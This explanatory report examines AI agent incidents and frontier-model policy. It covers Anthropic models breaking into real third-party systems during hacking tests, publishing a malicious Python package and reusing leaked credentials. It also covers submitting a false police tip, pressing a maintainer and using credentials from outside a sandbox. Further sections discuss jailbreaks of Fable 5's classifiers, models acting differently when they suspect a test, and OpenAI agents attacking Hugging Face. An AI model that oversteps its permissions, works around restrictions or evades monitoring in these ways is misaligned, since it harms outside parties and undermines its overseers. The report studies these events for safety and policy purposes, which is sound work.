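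One fictional company happened to share its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and broke in, gaining access to several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop.

Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programmers install software, expecting its fictional target to install it. It needed an email address to open an account there, and thought it needed a phone number to get one. After failing to find a free number or raise money for one, it found an email provider that did not require one. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies checking new software. One system leaked its credentials,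 and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's database.

An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It looked for the target elsewhere, scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into a third party's systems. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to leave the exercise, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. It had no way to leave, and went on to attack a real third party's machine. The four cases involved seven runs, each by a single agent and lasting 10 to 34 hours.

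### How mistaken was the mistaken belief?

In July Anthropic attributed the break-ins mainly to operational failure. Its models had called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, and Anthropic accepted that this was what they believed. In a reassessment on 9 September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs. It now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

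In the Mythos 5 case, the model changed its mind about whether the systems were real. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run, without the surrounding story, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly identified such evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also restarted the model from just before it committed to publishing the package, and made the evidence that the internet was real more obvious. The share of restarts in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned that route every time only when Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the system was live on the public internet. In 22% of those restarts, it looked for a simulated way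 to do the same thing.

Much of this behavior looks like momentum. Anthropic restarted the model near its harmful actions with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it, and never when there was no reminder. An instruction at the start of a thousand-action run may therefore have much less effect than its author expects.

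The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it first appeared. When Anthropic restarted it from the point where it had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it would stop within 100 actions would be

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%

If the decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is nearer the truth.

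Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, and other AI models did much of the scoring. But the results count against Anthropic's earlier account, which was more favorable to its models, and the comparisons between restarts don't depend on a model's stated reasons being true. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

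### Seven runs out of how many?

There were six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic widened its search in August, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training that had nothing to do with hacking. It found the same four cases, which covered seven runs, and nothing else as severe. Those seven runs amount to about one in 69 million of all the transcripts scanned, or one in 1.3 million of the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access.

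Anthropic then simulated the conditions behind the Mythos 5 case. In the simulation, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The rates differ so much because they describe different conditions. Most of the 481 million transcripts contained no opportunity to attack anybody, while the simulation contained mostly such opportunities. AISI's rate of one in twelve falls between the two and includes failed attempts, which Anthropic's count of break-ins leaves out. Estimating the risk of a particular agent requires the rate for similar tasks with the same permissions, and nobody has published one for most kinds of work.

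### Forms, maps and a homicide tip

Anthropic's next disclosure, on 9 October, described cases closer to ordinary work. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reported that most were forms of what the company called "persistence", in which a model that cannot finish a task works around a restriction. The cases came from tests and from use by Anthropic's staff, and many began with an unclear or impossible task.

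Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes three incidents. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, hit an error while using a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and ran its own commands there to finish the calculation. Mythos 5 obtained public data that normally costs money by using access tokens, or digital keys, that a local government's map sends to every visitor's browser. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, it was trying to work out where a photograph was taken. When a research model could not open its practice copy of a government form, it filled in and submitted the real one several times in the same test.

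The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip, claiming to remember "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

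The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later and told the police on 7 October, a delay the department called "unacceptable". Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and did not intend to deceive anyone. That is plausible, since the model was filling in a form meant for tips and had nothing to gain from a false one. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* summarises the company's report, which described the impact of all these cases as minimal.

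### Three kinds of unsanctioned action

In some cases the agent was wrong about its situation, in others it worked around a restriction it had noticed, and in others it misled somebody outside the test. Working around a restriction is different from evading monitoring, because an agent that finds another way to reach a blocked page has extended its access, but anyone who reads the record can still see what it did.

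| Case | Kind | Planning | Coordination | Evading monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 enters a company with the fictional target's name | Mistaken belief that the target was allowed | Long | None | None |
| Mythos 5 publishes a harmful package | Mistaken belief, poorly justified | Long, with many failed steps | None | None intended |
| Research model enters strangers' systems | Mistaken belief that they were simulated | Long | None | None |
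| Early Opus 4.6 attacks a third party | Mistaken belief that it was part of the exercise | Several steps | None | None |
| Haiku 4.5 submits a form, expecting another confirmation page | Mistaken belief about the website | Little | None | None |
| Mythos Preview runs commands on a university server | Working around a restriction | Several steps | None | None |
| Mythos 5 uses a map's access tokens | Working around a restriction | Little | None | None |
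| Research model submits a real government form | Working around a restriction | Little | None | None |
| Haiku 4.5 sends a false homicide tip | Misleading a third party, probably without intent | Little | None | None |
| Mythos 5 presses a maintainer | Deceiving third parties | Long | Some, through reused accounts | Some |

Some of these cases could be classified differently. Mythos 5's package was a trap for whoever installed it, so it would count as deception if the model knew the internet was real. The agent's pressure on the maintainer would be reclassified in the opposite direction if the agent thought he was part of the exercise. Still, only one case in the table involved coordination between copies or an attempt to hide.

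The other incidents went unnoticed because nobody was looking for them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the break-ins, and nobody found the January case until August. AISI's agents had been active for about three days when the alarm went off, because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. One kind of monitor would also have missed the package case. Anthropic tested new software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness on the record of that case. Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which unintentionally led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

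### Access, and what the agent does with it

Four of the ten cases needed so little planning that a threshold based on time horizons would have missed them. Haiku 4.5 needed only a web browser and a form to fill in. Better access control would have covered both the small model and the large ones, and Anthropic believes its four break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. It has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour. By that reasoning, a company deciding how to use an agent should first consider what the agent can access.

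In AISI's table, all seven models had the same open internet access, but five of them did nothing unsanctioned in 44 runs. Access was necessary, but the choice of model also made a large difference. The choice of model also affected how much harm was possible, since a false tip takes one step and the attack on the maintainer took many. Planning ability affects how severe an incident is much more than whether one occurs.

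A more capable model is not necessarily more dangerous. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 came out after Mythos 5 and behaved better in Anthropic's simulation, perhaps because of changes in training. They took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the improvement may not hold on real systems.

Small changes to the task also had large effects. Anthropic gave its research model an approved way to abandon a broken exercise and promised not to penalise it for doing so. When Anthropic restarted the model at the point where its target had disappeared, the model quit within four turns every time, though it had the same hacking skill and connections as before. Early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times before it attacked anyone, so a working way to quit might have prevented that case as well.

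## Claude Mythos and the decision to restrict a release

In April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the public. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic did not think its existing safeguards could stop strangers from using that skill in attacks. Anthropic based its decision on this one ability, not on whether the model counted as AGI.

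### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them and developed many exploits without human guidance.

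Anthropic described three examples. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a video program that much other software relies on, where automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the mistake. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

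Developers had already fixed all three. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details of the flaw. Nobody can work back from the string to the flaw, but once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can check that they produce the same string and so confirm what Anthropic knew in April.

Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could search their own systems for flaws. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

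Anthropic intended the scheme, which it called Project Glasswing, to give defenders time to fix flaws. It expected other developers, some of them less careful, to have similar models before long, so its lead would help only if defenders used that time.

Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning. A developer would struggle to build a model that is excellent at writing software but cannot attack it, because both tasks use the same skills. The developer can, however, control who uses the model and for what.

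### What outside testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles that each test a single skill. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested Mythos Preview on the 32-step simulated attack that GPT-5.5 later completed. It was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

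AISI then received a newer version of the same model. It finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also finished a second exercise, on a simulated industrial site, that no model had completed before.

Success on long plans is very sensitive to small improvements. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, the success rate per step would be

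0.3^(1/32) ≈ 96.3% for the first version
0.6^(1/32) ≈ 98.4% for the second

so a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the chance of finishing. Ten attempts are also very few. If the two versions were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded overall, luck alone would give the newer one at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. The result on the industrial exercise makes luck a less likely explanation.

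Both exercises start with the attacker already inside the network, have no active defenders, and carry no penalty for setting off alarms. They therefore test multi-step planning well but barely test evasion. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and considered the two skills separately. For developing exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics who had said the two models were equally good had used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests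 on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

The results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support this doubt. Its developers had already checked it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so an ordinary company's software probably has more flaws left to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers,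 though the model discovered no new types of flaw.

Epoch AI thought the practical gain in finding flaws probably came from fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious, which both save people time. If that is right, the thousands of flaws Anthropic announced were weaker evidence for withholding the model than its skill at exploiting them.

### One model under two names

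On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a successor model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from judging no safeguard sufficient to selling a public version.

The two versions differ only in their safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for three kinds of use: hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier detects one of these, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Opus 4.8 is a weaker model that was already on sale, so an attacker gains nothing new and an ordinary user still gets an answer. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, because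 some attacks can be seen only across many requests.

Anthropic said the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but almost all the people affected are probably doing nothing wrong. Suppose one session in 1,000 is malicious, and the classifiers catch 99% of those sessions and wrongly interrupt 4% of the rest. In a million sessions, they would stop 990 malicious ones and interrupt 39,960 harmless ones, about 40 for each malicious one. Security staff and biologists would account for a disproportionate share of the harmless sessions interrupted.

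Users can sometimes get past such safeguards by wording requests in unusual ways, which is known as jailbreaking. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful uses, while a narrow one unlocks a single behaviour. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said that ruling out universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

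### The government intervenes after three days

On the evening of 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and that officials had described only a possible narrow jailbreak.

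The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, set off the chain of events. Amazon's cloud business was a Glasswing partner, one of the companies Anthropic had chosen to help defend against such models.

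More than 100 cybersecurity experts demanded that the government reverse its decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*). Anthropic argued that the jailbreak revealed nothing special. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself when it badly wanted its product back on sale, but other developers could repeat them, which makes them more persuasive than a general assurance.

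The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that it was unclear what officials had required of Anthropic. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the government lifted the remaining controls. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to test new models and their safeguards.

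Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but causes more interruptions during ordinary programming. This made the model somewhat less useful in order to prevent something that, if Anthropic's tests are right, a much smaller model could already do.

The company proposed judging future jailbreaks by four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much effort it takes to turn them into a real attack, and how easily other people could find them. The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion and apparently on the second. Officials had a reason to act before anyone had assessed this, since a narrow jailbreak can be the first sign of a wider one. But every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, and recalling every model with one would, as Anthropic said, stop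 nearly all new releases.

### Between release and refusal

Anthropic kept the arrangement, replacing both versions in September, and again on 9 November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, and about 60% fewer cybersecurity-related requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are just as hard to get past. Organisations apply for Mythos 5.2 through one programme for security work and another for the life sciences.

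A developer with a model like this has several options besides selling it without restrictions or withholding it, and Anthropic used most of them in eight months.

| Option | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Selected partners only | Mythos Preview, April | The developer picks the defenders, and others wait |
| Approval by application, with several levels of access | The security programme expanded in October | An organisation needs approval before it needs help |
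| A product that uses the model for one purpose | Claude Security, which scans customers' code with Mythos 5.2 | Customers can do only what the product allows |
| Release to everyone, with a weaker model answering risky requests | Fable 5 and its successors | It interrupts legitimate work, and jailbreaks are possible |

The third option has received less attention than the others but may be among the most useful. Business customers of Claude Security can have Mythos 5.2 check their code without being approved to use the model itself. They receive only a list of flaws, so a criminal posing as a customer would get much less than he would from direct access.

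A decision to withhold a model also has to be reconsidered constantly, because cheaper models soon gain the same abilities. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete hacking tasks, Mythos Preview finished 29.2% of runs. In November, Anthropic reported 67.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Opus 5.5 is an ordinary product that the company recommends for most work. The tasks may have changed between the two results, so the exact gap is uncertain. Even so, a model much like the one Anthropic kept from the public in April would no longer stand out by its abilities alone.

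GPT-5.5, a model from another company, raises the same problem. In AISI's tests it finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview, and by June it was on public sale. On Epoch AI's index it was about four months' progress behind Mythos Preview. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders a few months at most, though they were fixing flaws much faster than usual during that time.

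Restricting who may use a model does little to control what the model does on its own. Mythos 5 was available only to approved organisations, yet during AISI's tests it pressed a real software maintainer to accept harmful code. Anthropic has since tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

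That is a large improvement, especially as the newer models are also better hackers. However, both 5.2 versions were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests.

### When the safeguards stopped the defenders

These safeguards hindered Hugging Face in July, when the leading American models refused to help it investigate the attack and it had to turn to a Chinese one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that AI help let the company's staff reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

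Someone using a model to investigate a break-in shows it the attacker's commands and asks what they do. An attacker who wanted to improve those commands might submit the same text with nearly the same question. A classifier given only the text cannot reliably tell the investigator from the attacker, and Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to block ambiguous requests. The stricter a company makes its classifiers, the more often they block investigators in Hugging Face's position.

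In July the restrictions affected only the defenders, because OpenAI had switched off the agents' equivalent filters for its test. Criminals can also get around the filters, either by using a model without them or by spending time on jailbreaks, but a company under attack has no time for that.

Approval programmes are the obvious remedy, because they let a company judge the customer as well as the text of a request. They help an organisation in an emergency only if it has already applied. Large banks will do this, but small open-source projects may not. An emergency procedure for victims of an attack would help some of the organisations that had not applied, although attackers would certainly try to use it.

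### AI as a normal technology

All these measures rest on the assumption that a jump in a model's ability can soon cause a jump in harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to include technologies that transformed society, such as electricity and the internet. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

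On their account, test scores can rise in a day, but a new ability affects the world only after people have built it into products and organisations have changed how they work. Electricity is the usual example. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged buildings and work around them, which took decades.

This leads to an objection to watching for particular abilities. In *The newsletter at a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor summarize one essay about AGI as saying that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. Another essay argues that safety isn't a property of a model, and that trying to make a model nobody can misuse is like trying to make a computer nobody can use for bad things. If they are right, AI developers should put less effort into deciding which models to hold back, and everyone else should put more into making software, banks and hospitals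 harder to damage.

The June episode fits their argument fairly well. Officials treated the model as the source of danger and recalled it within three days, based on a technique that seems to have given attackers nothing new. GPT-5.5 also fits. It was on public sale and its hacking skills were not far behind those of Mythos Preview, yet no wave of catastrophic attacks had followed by June.

Kapoor has compared Mythos with fuzzing tools. A fuzzer feeds a program enormous numbers of random or damaged inputs and records which ones make it crash, since a crash often points to a vulnerability. Attackers can run a fuzzer as easily as anyone, but the tools ended up helping defenders because developers could run them on their own code before releasing it and fix whatever they found, leaving attackers to look for flaws the developers had missed.

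Project Glasswing applied the same reasoning. It gave Mythos to the people who could repair the code before others had it, and the number of recorded flaws rose sharply. Mythos found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg that the automated tools had passed over five million times, which suggests that it can find flaws fuzzers miss. That makes it a better fuzzer, which by Kapoor's reasoning should eventually make software safer.

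### Where the comparison is weakest

Fuzzers find crashes, but someone with rare skill must then work out whether a crash allows an attack and write the exploit. The difficulty of that second stage has long protected organisations that are slow to install fixes. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview's clearest advance in that stage. The comparison with fuzzing is therefore sound for finding flaws, where the evidence of a jump in ability is weak, but doubtful for exploiting them, where the evidence is strong.

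Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the slowness of institutions, but that slowness can also work against defenders. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a fix, and attackers used to need 40 days to turn a published fix into a working exploit, which left the hospital ten days to spare. If a model cuts the attackers' time to two days, the hospital is exposed for 28 days, even though it installs fixes as quickly as before. Epoch AI expected that if Mythos-level skills became widely available, organisations would have to install fixes much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

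Criminals also face delays because they have to choose victims, move stolen money and avoid the police, and a better exploit does little to help with any of that. The added danger to the hospital depends on whether writing exploits was what held the criminals back, and for some groups it was not.

Another critic, oliviahelens, calls the essay seriously flawed in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. She suspects that it is popular mainly because people, herself included, would like it to be true. Even if she is right about that, the essay could still be correct. Her more substantial worry is that people who accept the essay's argument will put off governing AI and aligning it with human intentions.

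That worry has less force against the later version of the argument. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 10 November 2026) charts attitudes to AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. People who take only the first seriously expect superintelligence to sweep the bottlenecks away, a view Kapoor and colleagues find among many chief executives of AI companies. The three writers take both seriously, and think that quadrant has been missing from the debate.

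They call for "dramatic institutional change" and list alignment as one of many defences against AI risks. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. They also want evidence on whether AI will come to improve itself, and have founded a non-profit research organisation to study this and the bottlenecks.

On Mythos, this leaves them closer to Anthropic than the slogan suggests, because a $100 million programme to repair the world's software is a resilience project. The restriction itself remains in dispute. Anthropic thought defenders needed a head start, while the 2025 essay warned that efforts to keep AI in few hands would concentrate power and could leave society more brittle. The experience of the maintainers who had to wait for access, and of Hugging Face in July, supports that warning, but the speed at which Mythos Preview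 turned flaws into exploits supports Anthropic's view.

### Gates and ladders

Both sides would have to agree that the same ability matters much more in some hands than in others. The CSIS paper on evaluating models, which Carter Musheno wrote after the Hugging Face attack, offers a way to assess the difference. In its terms, a gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, such as a criminal group or a state. A ladder is whatever the actor can use to reach the gate, including money, expertise, equipment and access. Every actor already has some of these resources, and AI may supply some of the ones it lacks. A higher gate means that the harm is harder to achieve, not that it would be worse.

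If three actors wanted to extort money from a company, a model as good at writing exploits as Mythos would help each of them differently. An established criminal gang may already have ways to collect payments, people who negotiate with victims, and stolen passwords for the company's network. If it lacks only someone who can write exploits, the model would give it the last ability it needs. A teenager acting alone would gain the same ability but would still lack a way to collect the money safely. A state's intelligence service has had all of these abilities for years, so the model would mostly make it faster.

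This is why AISI's results need careful reading. Its 32-step exercise begins inside the network and has no defenders, so it covers the middle stages of an attack. The gang with stolen passwords has already completed the early stages, so the result is highly relevant to its victims. For the teenager, the exercise leaves out most of the difficulty.

In biology, a model's high score doesn't necessarily mean that people can use it to cause harm. In one study that CSIS describes, people without expertise who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for producing a virus, compared with people using only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean a success rate of about 54% for the group using the model. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed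 the lab work. The models could help with planning, but the participants still lacked practical skill.

Experts with a laboratory face different obstacles. Researchers recently used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. This is an advance for people who already have specialists and equipment, but it is almost useless to a novice.

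Musheno wants evaluators to state which harm and which actor they have in mind, what that actor already has, which obstacle the model removes and which remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders. The Amazon jailbreak would probably have passed this test quickly, because several other models offered the same ability. Mythos Preview's exploit writing would not have passed in April, because it gave many attackers an ability they lacked and could not buy cheaply.

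The method works less well when nobody has chosen the harm. In July the actors were the agents, and no evaluator would have listed 1,200 copies trying to fool a scorer alongside the gang and the teenager. The agents' resources included large computing budgets, credentials that one of them found on the internet, and one another. OpenAI had deliberately supplied only some of these, so a list drawn up before the test would have missed several that mattered.

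## Rules written around abilities in company policies and draft laws

A rule based on abilities needs a trigger that someone can check and a response tied to that trigger. AI companies wrote such rules before governments did. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and the version in force during the July attack dates from April 2025.

### Triggers in the companies' own policies

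None of the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) depends on whether a model is AGI. OpenAI tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two levels for each. A model at the High level could make a known route to severe harm much easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

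OpenAI puts planning and evading monitoring on a second list, which it calls Research Categories. This list is for abilities that either need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously or are dangerous mainly because they weaken safeguards against other harms.

| Ability | OpenAI's trigger | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long sequence of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction | A report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category |
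| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving people, sabotaging safeguards or colluding with the models that oversee it | Safeguards that hold up against this behaviour, under the same condition |
| Autonomous replication | Surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown, to the point of causing severe harm | Promotion to a tracked category |
| Cybersecurity, Critical level | Hacking many well-defended systems unaided, or planning and executing new kinds of attack | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

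Neither list has an entry for copies of a model coordinating with one another. The closest entries are collusion with overseeing models and self-replication, but neither describes the July attack, in which OpenAI itself started all 1,200 agents and the agents organised among themselves.

The 2023 framework tracked autonomy as a separate category. In 2025 OpenAI moved long-range autonomy and replication to the research list because it thought its account of how they would cause harm was not yet mature. A model can therefore excel at long unsupervised work without triggering any requirements, unless it also reaches High in a tracked category. This is defensible, since some long unsupervised work, such as spending a week writing a novel, is harmless. But it also means the abilities that are hardest to measure trigger the fewest requirements.

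Other companies chose different triggers. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy used the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. If a model reached this level, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had identified and reduced the risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework had the trigger closest to the concern about evasion. It applied to a model that understood its situation well enough, and was stealthy enough, that the company could not rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The company's first response was to use software to monitor the model's written reasoning, which it expected to work only until models could reason in ways that people cannot monitor.

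A junior researcher needs a wide range of skills, so Anthropic's trigger is closer to general ability than the other two, but a model could meet it without being able to run a shop or teach a class.

### Thresholds that are late or ambiguous

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement also comes fairly close to general ability. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. The online post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this would come too late, because seven months at five times the 2024 pace would bring almost three years of progress before the rule applied. OpenAI has not defined a generation or "several months", and self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator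 in its safety report on GPT-5.5. According to the post, Anthropic used twice the normal pace as its threshold.

The post suggests halting development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. With about 167 working hours in a month, that is roughly 333 hours. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach it in

log₂(333 / 27) × 3.6 ≈ 13 months

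or around the end of 2027. A company could plan for a threshold like this. However, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. A company facing a halt would have every reason to argue about the counting.

Ambiguous wording had already caused a dispute in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework's table lists safeguards against misalignment among the requirements for large-scale internal use of such a model. Critics accused OpenAI of not putting them in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which the model had not shown. That phrase appears in the column describing the risk but not in the column listing what OpenAI must do, so both sides could cite the text.

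OpenAI was also relying on the absence of an ability it could not yet measure rigorously. The July agents worked for days without direction, so the same defence is much harder to use for later models.

### Did the July attack reach "Critical"?

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days, flaws that a program's maintainers don't yet know about, without human intervention. The exploits must work and be "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

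Four days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Nolan (2026) quoted several people who thought the attack met this standard, in a Fortune article on whether OpenAI had crossed its own red lines. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the model "looks awfully like" it met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disagreed. Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the attack met the standard on a plain reading, because the agents had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-days. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not qualify, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

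The attack only weakly fits the first definition. The agents found and used unknown flaws by themselves, but they entered a handful of systems, which is hard to describe as "many" critical ones. Johnson acknowledged that "all severity levels" might require something more serious, such as taking over the core of an operating system.

The second definition fits better. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so they had even less direction than the definition allows. Whether their strategy was novel is debatable, since Recorded Future found most of the techniques familiar. But OpenAI's own examples of dangerous novelty include new ways of controlling an attack remotely, and the agents improvised theirs from public websites. It is also unclear whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the agents reached its production database through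 ordinary misconfigurations, which suggests that it was not. But its monitoring did catch the agents, while OpenAI's did not.

Both definitions also describe what "a model" can do, but about 700 agents carried out the attack, and they probably got further by sharing discoveries than any of them could have alone. OpenAI could therefore test one agent at a time and correctly rate the model below Critical, and an attack like this one could still happen.

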